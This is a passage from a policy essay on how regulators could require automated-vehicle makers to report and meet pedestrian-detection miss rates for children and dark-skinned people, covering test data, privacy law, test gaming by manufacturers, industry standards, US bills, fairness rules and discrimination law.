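If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 results provide only as much information as 81 independent ones. A rule should therefore require manufacturers to report the number of different people as well as the number of recordings, with a margin of error for each group.

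### Logs, hidden tests, simulation and mannequins

A manufacturer's driving logs can include far more children than researchers could film, but a log of detections omits the people the car never detected. Manufacturers can recover some of the misses. If the car detects a child at 20 metres, software can trace the child back through earlier images to establish when the child first came into view. This doesn't work for a child the car never detected, so human annotators would also have to search a random sample of the raw recordings.

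A regulator could keep a hidden test set, as NIST does, but the set would need data from each vehicle's own sensors. To collect it, testers could park several manufacturers' cars side by side and have volunteers of known height and skin tone walk past at measured distances, by day and by night. Children could take part safely, with a parent's permission, because the cars would be parked. The recordings would lack the blur and vibration of a moving car. Recruiting thousands of volunteers would be expensive, but manufacturers could share the cost.

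Simulation is useful for varying a pedestrian's height or skin tone alone, once testers have shown that the detector responds to simulated people as it does to real ones. Mannequins are better for dangerous situations, such as a child running into the road.

A regulator could also examine the training data. *Verification of Vulnerable Road User Pre-Crash Scenarios in Vision-Based Safety Applications* describes a process for comparing a system's training images with the situations that typically precede crashes. A manufacturer might discover, for example, that it had almost no images of wheelchair users crossing at night. This check requires few resources and can be done early in development, but a detector can still perform badly on a group that appears often in its training images.

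The best source of data depends on the group. Logs are best for height, because the car can measure it and the logs cover many pedestrians. For skin tone, tests with volunteers are best because testers can measure it properly.

### Privacy and the labelling of skin tone

Labelling skin tone raises legal problems that measuring height mostly avoids. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain restricts the use of personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin. Skin tone is not the same as race, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the restrictions can apply to data that reveals a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. The restrictions could therefore apply to a file that links a recognisable face to a skin-tone label.

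The law makes exceptions, including for explicit consent and for a substantial public interest laid down in legislation. A vehicle rule that expressly required figures by skin tone, with safeguards for the images, could provide the legal basis. Without such a rule, a cautious manufacturer might decide it was safer not to check. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias in high-risk systems, but this provision does not apply directly to vehicles covered by type approval.

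The United States has no general federal privacy law. Several states classify data that reveals race as sensitive, and Illinois requires consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. A human annotator who judges skin tone from a photograph probably doesn't create such a scan, but software that maps the face before judging skin tone might.

Consent solves most of these problems, which is another reason to use volunteers. With street recordings, a manufacturer could reduce the risk by blurring faces, but annotators would have to label skin tone first. If the manufacturer then deleted the originals, an auditor could not check the labels. As a compromise, the manufacturer could keep a random sample of originals for a limited time. Published crash data also carries a risk, because neighbours could identify a nine-year-old from the date and street of a collision. Publishing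 an age band would protect the child better than publishing an exact age.

### Who sees the figures

Manufacturers have a reasonable claim to secrecy about how their software works. A miss rate for children reveals little about that, but the confidence threshold and the images on which the detector failed could help a competitor. A rule could require manufacturers to publish the results for each group, with sample sizes and margins of error, and to give the rest only to the regulator and independent auditors. The regulator should appoint the auditors, because auditors chosen and paid by manufacturers would have a reason to be lenient.

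The SELF DRIVE Act would keep more of the evidence private. A manufacturer would have to prepare a safety case but would give it to NHTSA only on request. Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, called this "problematic" because manufacturers would not have to submit safety cases routinely. NHTSA would have to suspect a problem with children before asking for the evidence about them.

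The bill would also stop states from requiring crash reports from manufacturers of automated driving systems unless the requirements were identical to the federal ones. California, for example, could not require manufacturers to report a victim's age if the federal form omitted it. Brooks (2026) warned a House subcommittee that some of the proposals before it would eliminate state and local laws that protect road users.

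### Gaming and software updates

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A manufacturer could similarly lower the confidence threshold for detecting pedestrians during a test, then raise it on the road. Testers could make this harder by taking cars from ordinary service and comparing their settings and false activations with the manufacturer's filings.

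A manufacturer could also improve its figures by leaving out people who are small in the image or partly hidden, as Li and colleagues did for research. A rule should specify whom to count, such as everyone who is at least partly visible and close enough that the car needs to react.

Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable if manufacturers can take the test repeatedly. Suppose a company submits 20 versions of its software, each with a true miss rate of 5 percent, to a test with 500 children. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically miss only about 3.2 percent of the children, by luck. The regulator could limit the number of attempts and regularly replace some of the recordings.

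Software updates also complicate reporting, because a figure for one version may not apply to the next. The fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses came in a routine software update. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that should cover software updates.

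Testing an update takes fewer people than comparing two groups, because testers can run both versions on the same recordings. Suppose the old version misses 110 of 2,200 children and the new one misses 140. If each version were tested on different children, that difference would fall just short of statistical significance. But suppose both were tested on the same children, and the new version missed 60 whom the old one had detected and detected 30 whom the old one had missed. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 400 tests. A rule could require this comparison for every release that affects detection, and a full new test once a year.

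### What industry standards already ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers topics including testing, data and metrics. According to UL, the standard does not include performance criteria or define what counts as a pass. GlobalSpec explains that developers must consider all of the many points it lists and argue that the risk is acceptable. A manufacturer could therefore rely on an average for all pedestrians, as it could under the UN regulation.

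UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* suggests, for example, that a safety case for avoiding pedestrians could rely on the actions "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". The first action protects only people whom the car has detected, so the argument could leave out pedestrians it misses. A complete safety case would also need a claim that the car detects pedestrians early enough, with separate evidence for small ones.

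ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't make out a child at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on the same ideas. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of training data that lacks a type of animal, which the software then fails to detect on the road. The problem with children is harder to notice because training data usually includes some, so an engineer who looked only for missing categories would not find it.

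IEEE 7003, a standard on bias in algorithms, comes closest to a rule on reporting by group. Developers have to identify the people whom a system may affect, consider whether the data represents them, and document how they dealt with bias. But the standard covers algorithms of every kind, so it does not specify distances, light levels or height bands for pedestrians. A regulator could adopt the standard's process and add its own list of groups and measurements.

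### Proposals from legislators, advocates and industry

Li and colleagues call for regulations that protect everyone, and for policies aimed at the pedestrians whom detectors are more likely to miss, but they do not propose a particular reporting rule. The most specific legislative proposal on skin tone is the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*. As introduced in February, it would require NHTSA to amend its automatic braking standard to cover vulnerable road users across "the entire range of colors and complexions presented by skin, clothing, and protective gear". Rep. Yvette Clarke sponsored the bill with Joe Neguse, and her office says that systems would have to work regardless of skin tone, by day and by night (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2026).

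The bill does not require reporting figures by group, and NHTSA would have to decide how to test an "entire range" of skin tones. The bill would also keep the existing standard's September 2029 deadline, ruling out the two-year delay NHTSA proposed in November.

In May 2026 the bill became part of a larger transport package after a bipartisan compromise, according to The White Line (2026), a road safety charity that campaigned for the bill. The charity's description of the legislation mentions cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users but not skin tone. Consumer Reports and Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* describe the braking provision as covering bicyclists and motorcyclists. The compromise may have removed the wording on skin tone.

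The SELF DRIVE Act is broader and would require an automated driving system to be able to detect and respond appropriately to "any vulnerable road user likely to be present" where it operates. This covers children and dark-skinned people without naming them. The bill would also let NHTSA define such abilities more precisely, so the agency could require separate evidence for each height band or skin tone without new legislation.

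Another bill, described in Congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*, would require companies to report mileage every month by vehicle model, software version, road type and location, along with crashes that injured vulnerable road users. The mileage would let NHTSA calculate injury rates. If the crash reports also included age, NHTSA could compare children with adults, though probably only after combining data from several years and software versions.

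Safety groups have asked for better tests and better data. In 2020 a coalition of more than 55 groups proposed a "vision test" for driverless cars that would cover all roads and weather, according to Smart Cities Dive. In its *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee*, Consumer Reports asks that automated vehicles detect and respond appropriately to all road users. The framework in Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* would require companies to collect and share standardised, detailed data.

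An industry group representing Waymo and other companies has pushed for the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The bill would give companies one set of national rules and let them build vehicles without steering wheels. This support suggests that companies prefer a safety case they write themselves to a test that a regulator designs, though it doesn't show that they oppose reporting figures by pedestrian group.

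Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Covington reports that industry comments suggested few companies would join, and that safety advocates doubted a voluntary programme could be comprehensive enough. A company whose cars did badly with children would have the least reason to volunteer its figures. But a compulsory rule would face political resistance, because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory action.

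U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, issued on 3 September 2026, promises the first federal safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. Fischer reports that NHTSA is working on an advance notice, which invites comments before the agency drafts a rule. NHTSA could use the notice to ask manufacturers which figures they already calculate by height, age or skin tone, and what it would cost to file them.

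## Setting performance thresholds for groups

Even with figures for each group, a regulator still has to decide which results are good enough. It could set a performance threshold for each group, such as a miss rate of at most 5 percent for both children and adults. The car would not need to distinguish children from adults, because testers choose the mannequins or volunteers, know each one's height and skin tone, and can sort the results by group afterwards.

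A separate confidence threshold for each group would require the car to classify people as it drives. For example, if the software accepted a score of 0.2 for a child but required 0.5 for an adult, it would have to classify a faint shape as a child before determining whether it was a person. A maker could get much of the same benefit by lowering the threshold for all short figures, or for everyone on streets near schools. Skin tone has no similar substitute, so a separate threshold would require the car to classify pedestrians by skin colour.

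### Four rules and three invented systems

Take three invented systems, and suppose that 3 percent of the pedestrians they encounter are children, as in Li and colleagues' photographs.

| System | Miss rate, adults | Miss rate, children | Adults missed per 10,000 encounters | Children missed per 10,000 encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 194 | 18 | 212 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 485 | 15 | 500 |
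| C | 1% | 4% | 97 | 12 | 109 |

C is better than A and B for both adults and children. Whether it would be approved depends on how the regulator writes the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same floor for every group | No group's miss rate above 5% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Cap on the gap | Miss rates no more than 2 points apart | Fails (4 points) | Passes (0 points) | Fails (3 points) |
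| Best result for the worst-off group | The lowest miss rate for whichever group fares worst | Third (6%) | Second (5%) | First (4%) |
| Floor weighted by severity | Miss rate times a severity weight, here 1 for adults and 1.2 for children, no higher than 5% | Fails (7.2%) | Fails (6%) | Passes (4.8%) |

Only B meets the cap on the gap between groups, although it misses nearly five times as many people as C. The same thing would happen with real detectors. Of the eight that Li and colleagues tested, only CSP and MGAN would pass a cap of 15 points, and they missed 50 and 47 percent of children. Cascade R-CNN would fail because its gap was 21 points, although it missed only 27 percent of children and 5 percent of adults. A performance floor that let detectors miss at most 30 percent of each group would pass Cascade R-CNN and Faster R-CNN and fail the other six.

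A cap can also block improvements. Suppose a car misses 3 percent of adults and 5 percent of children, and a software update would bring it to C's 1 and 4 percent. The update would help both groups, but the gap would grow from 2 points to 3, so the maker could not release it. The maker could comply by making the new software worse at detecting adults, so that it missed 2 percent of them. That would add 97 missed adults per 10,000 encounters and would not help any children.

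Adding a minimum performance requirement to the cap on the gap between groups would keep out systems that are equally bad for everyone. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters similarly limits both the gap and the overall error. But C would still fail.

The rule favouring the best result for the worst-off group only works when there are rival systems to compare, so it suits a city choosing a taxi operator better than an authority approving one vehicle. An authority could still use it to decide where to set the floor. In the Federal Register, NHTSA refused to lower its braking standard to match poor performers, and observed that manufacturers design systems to meet whatever thresholds regulators set. If the floor stayed at 5 percent for a decade, the maker of C would have little reason to improve its system, so the regulator should tighten the floor as the best systems get better.

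### Equality, or priority to the worst off

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making some people worse off and nobody better off for the sake of equality. Derek Parfit used it as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, a system that misses 2 percent of adults and 4 percent of children is in one way better than a system that misses 1 percent of adults and 4 percent of children, although it is better for no one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of passengers who will all die unless they throw someone overboard. Strict equality would favour letting everyone die. The paper argues that research on fair machine learning has adopted strict equality by default, and that enforcing it causes avoidable harm to everyone.

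Parfit proposed instead giving priority to the worse off, so that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. This priority depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, not on how they compare with others. He compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. By this reasoning, a regulator should care about C's 4 percent miss rate for children because it is high, and would gain nothing by making adults less safe.

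In defense of equality, Larry Temkin argued that a situation can be worse in some way without being worse for anyone, as when wicked people end up happier than good ones. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* also mentions a challenge from the philosopher Brown, who asks critics to explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect". But most people who value equality also value safety, so they could regret C's gap and still choose C over B. Only someone who cared solely about equality would have to choose B.

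Choosing between A and B is harder because each is better for one group. Compared with A, B misses 3 fewer children and 291 more adults per 10,000 encounters. A regulator who considered only the worst-off group would choose B. A regulator who totalled the misses, with extra weight for children, would choose B only if missing one child counted at least as much as missing 97 adults. Comparing individual risks also favours A, since switching to B lowers each child's chance of being missed by 1 percentage point and raises each adult's by 3. But children face the higher risk under A, so a regulator who gave them strong priority could still prefer B.

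### Choosing a severity weight

Weighting by severity is attractive because failing to detect a person does more harm if the collision is likely to kill them. The obvious weights are ratios of deaths to injuries, but these would reduce protection for children. Among pedestrians hit by the front of a light vehicle in 2019, NHTSA reported 2.3 deaths per 100 injuries for children under 15, compared with 8 for all ages and 22 for people aged 80 or over. A regulator that used these ratios would give children a weight of about 0.3 and let a car fail to detect more than 17 percent of them under a 5 percent limit.

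Those ratios partly reflect where the collisions happen. Roads with a 25 mph limit had 3.7 deaths per 100 injuries, and roads with a 45 mph limit had 26.5. If cars tend to hit children on slow streets, the ratios will make children look less vulnerable than they are. A fair weight would be based on comparing people of different ages hit at the same speed, and it might well give older people the most protection.

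Small differences in the weight also matter. C passes a 5 percent limit if the weight for children is 1.25 or less and fails if it is higher. Koopman objects to weights altogether in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, because a single weighted score lets the safety concerns of one set of people outweigh those of another. That is a good argument against combining all the groups into one score, but a weaker one against a limit that each group has to meet separately.

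### Moving risk onto vulnerable people

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen also argue that fewer deaths overall are not enough. They say that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups, such as children, people with darker skin, road workers and people with restricted mobility. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but where every remaining casualty is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable although it saves 900 lives overall.

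In his later essay, Koopman imagines that US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all the dead are children on marked school crossings, killed by speeding cars that ran a red light. This example combines two objections, since people might be as angry about the lawbreaking as about the ages of the dead. He separates the objections better in another example, where affluent people ride in robotaxis at no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 22,600 people would die each year, far fewer than now, but all of them would be pedestrians.

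Koopman mainly argues that the public would reject such outcomes, which is a prediction, and the public could be wrong. There is also a moral argument that doesn't depend on public opinion. The passenger chooses the ride and benefits from it, while the pedestrian bears an added risk without agreeing to it. Young children also can't be expected to protect themselves by watching for cars that detect them late.

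Koopman proposes separate requirements, all of which a vehicle has to meet. He takes the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough in every respect. One requirement is that total harm be no greater than with human drivers. Another is that no identifiable group face a substantive increase in risk. The group requirement differs from a cap on the gap between groups because it compares each group's risk with the risk that group faced from human drivers. C could pass even though it fails to detect more children than adults, as long as children are no less safe than they were with human drivers.

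The usual reply is that holding back a vehicle that is safer on average leads to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, automated cars that were 10 percent safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020 and saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, the cars had to be nearly perfect, arrived in 2040 and saved 580,000. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run, partly because the model assumed that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between the two extremes.

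The argument remains common. Zipper (2026), who is critical of it, says it implies that regulations which hinder deployment are "effectively killing people". The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* calls it "a straightforward moral arithmetic". The evidence for it is better now than in 2017, since Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Deaths alone are still too rare to prove much. At the US average of one per 74 million miles (cited by Koopman and Widen), human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

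But RAND's comparison involved a wait of 20 years, and meeting a floor for children might take months. If the figures for the invented fleet in the discussion of EU rules cover one year, human drivers would kill 95 adults and 5 children, and automated vehicles would kill 40 adults and 10 children. A three-month delay would lead to about 14 more adult deaths and about one fewer child death. If the maker brought child deaths back down to five a year during the delay, the improvement would make up for the additional deaths in two and a half years, or in 20 years if the delay lasted two years.

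The regulator could avoid much of this cost by letting the fleet start work with restrictions. For example, the cars could stay away from schools at the start and end of the school day until the maker had fixed the problem. This would work only if most of the extra danger to children was near schools.

### Human drivers as the benchmark

To enforce a rule against making any group less safe, a regulator needs to know how safe each group is now. Suppose human drivers fail to notice 3 percent of adults and 5 percent of children in time. C would pass, A would fail because it misses too many children, and B would fail because it misses too many adults. If human drivers missed only 3 percent of children, C would fail too. No one has measured human miss rates this way, so a regulator would have to compare injuries or deaths per mile instead.

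Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The average for human drivers also includes older cars with fewer safety features, drunk drivers, and driving in snow. A benchmark for children would have to match the streets they use and the hours they are out.

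Human drivers' safety record also differs by race. Raifman and Choma found 2.2 times as many pedestrian deaths per mile walked among Black Americans as among white Americans. If each group's benchmark were its current death rate with human drivers, a fleet that cut both rates by 10 percent would pass, but the ratio would still be 2.2. Holding the fleet to the white rate for everyone would be stricter, but it would make the company answerable for wide, dark roads and slow ambulances, which it doesn't control.

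Detection tests avoid this problem because testers can put every group on the same road in the same light. A regulator could therefore set the same minimum performance for every group in tests, and use each group's safety record with human drivers to check that no group is worse off once the vehicles are in service.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers believe that making a system fairer usually makes it less accurate. This can happen when developers have already reached the lowest average miss rate they can achieve, because they would already have made any change that helped children without raising the average. But developers often have room to improve. The maker of A could help both groups by matching C.

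Li and colleagues dispute the trade-off because the detectors they tested had both lower miss rates and smaller gaps between groups by day than at night. This is weak evidence because daylight makes detection easier. A developer choosing between two detectors for the same dark street could still face a trade-off.

Of their eight detectors, the general object detectors had larger age gaps than the pedestrian-specific ones (21 to 30 points, compared with 13 to 17), but they missed fewer children as well as far fewer adults. Among the general detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN had both lower miss rates and smaller gaps than YOLOX and RetinaNet, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and a smaller gap, although the better two are usually slower.

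Retraining has had mixed results too. Wilson and colleagues improved detection of both skin-tone groups by reweighting, while Khoshkdahan and colleagues narrowed a gap through further training but slightly raised the overall miss rate. Whether fairness reduces accuracy therefore depends on the remedy, and a regulator should be sceptical of a maker that cites a general trade-off without having tried any remedies.

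### False activations and remedies that help everyone

The maker of A could probably meet a 5 percent floor by lowering the confidence threshold for everyone, but the extra false activations could cause more rear-end crashes. NHTSA warns that it may treat excessive false activations as a safety defect.

Rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. According to NHTSA, those involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000 in 2019, or about 3 deaths for every 1,000 injuries. Among pedestrians hit by the front of a light vehicle, there were 80 deaths for every 1,000 injuries. A regulator that treated one rear-end injury as equal to one pedestrian injury would therefore overstate the harm from extra braking. Of the fatal rear-end crashes, 38 percent were on roads with a limit of 65 mph or more, where there are few pedestrians, so a maker could use a low confidence threshold on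 city streets and a higher one on motorways.

Waymo's cars were in 88 injury crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the back of another, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. The reduction for pedestrian crashes was much larger, at 93 percent, which suggests that rear-end crashes deserve attention. But the totals don't show how many of these crashes followed unnecessary braking, and in some the driver behind may have been inattentive. Koopman and Widen argue that safety figures should include rear-end crashes even when the other driver is legally to blame. Otherwise, a fleet could have twice as many of them as human drivers and still appear faultless.

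Other remedies, such as better sensing at night, help both groups without causing more false alarms. Faster R-CNN missed 25 percent of children by day and 34 percent at night, compared with 4.5 and 7.3 percent of adults. If a thermal camera or lidar made the system as good at night as by day, the nighttime miss rate would fall by about 9 points for children and 3 for adults, and the gap between them would narrow from 26 points to 20.5. Li and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, adjusting the brightness and contrast of the camera's images, but they did not test it, and brightening an image can't restore detail that the camera failed to record.

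Driving more slowly near schools may be the simplest remedy. The car in the earlier example, which detects people once they are 50 pixels tall, hit the child when travelling at 60 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would detect the child from 22 metres away and need about 21 metres to stop, so it would stop in time. Slowing down over a 500-metre stretch would add six seconds to the journey.

The car's miss rates would be the same at the lower speed, so a rule based only on miss rates would give the maker no credit for slowing the car down. A rule based on whether the car hits the pedestrian would give that credit.

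### Age, race and discrimination law

In the United States, a minimum performance threshold for children is much easier to defend in court than one for dark-skinned people. Courts generally uphold a government rule that distinguishes by age if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim. Vehicle rules already distinguish by age, for instance by setting separate injury limits for child dummies in air bag tests. A rule that classifies people by race must pass a far stricter test, called strict scrutiny, and few do. It must serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary.

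A minimum performance level for every skin tone might not count as a racial classification, because the car would have to meet the same standard for everyone and would not treat any pedestrian differently. Opponents could still argue that the government was sorting test volunteers by race. Defining the groups by how much light the skin reflects would make the rule easier to defend, since it would describe the range of surfaces a sensor has to detect. A limit on the gap in performance between groups would be riskier, because a maker could comply by detecting light-skinned people less well. Requiring cars to use a different confidence threshold for each skin tone would be riskier still, because the car would treat individuals differently by colour.

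US civil rights law offers pedestrians little help. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others without good reason. The doctrine applies in areas such as employment and housing, but no general federal law applies it to how well a private car detects pedestrians. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programmes that receive federal money, which could include a city's automated buses. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI. NHTSA could still set a safety standard that covers skin tone, but both steps make it less likely to propose one under this administration.

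The four-fifths rule from employment law, which Li and colleagues mention, would not work well either. US agencies use it as a warning sign of discrimination when one group's hiring rate is below 80 percent of another's. MGAN would narrowly pass such a test, because it detected 53 percent of children and 66 percent of adults. Faster R-CNN would fail, even though it detected more of both groups (74 percent of children and 95 percent of adults).

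Britain's Equality Act bans indirect discrimination by companies that serve the public, unless they can show the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The ban covers race, including colour, but it protects only adults from age discrimination in services. It is also unclear whether a taxi company provides a service to the pedestrians its cars pass. The transport minister's public sector equality duty, which covers age and race, is a more promising legal route.

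EU law has a similar split. A directive from 2000 bans indirect racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services, but no equivalent directive covers age outside employment. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by age, race and colour, and requires public authorities to make children's best interests a primary consideration. The Charter binds the European Commission when it writes type-approval rules. The Commission could therefore set minimum performance thresholds for both children and dark-skinned pedestrians with less legal risk than NHTSA would face.
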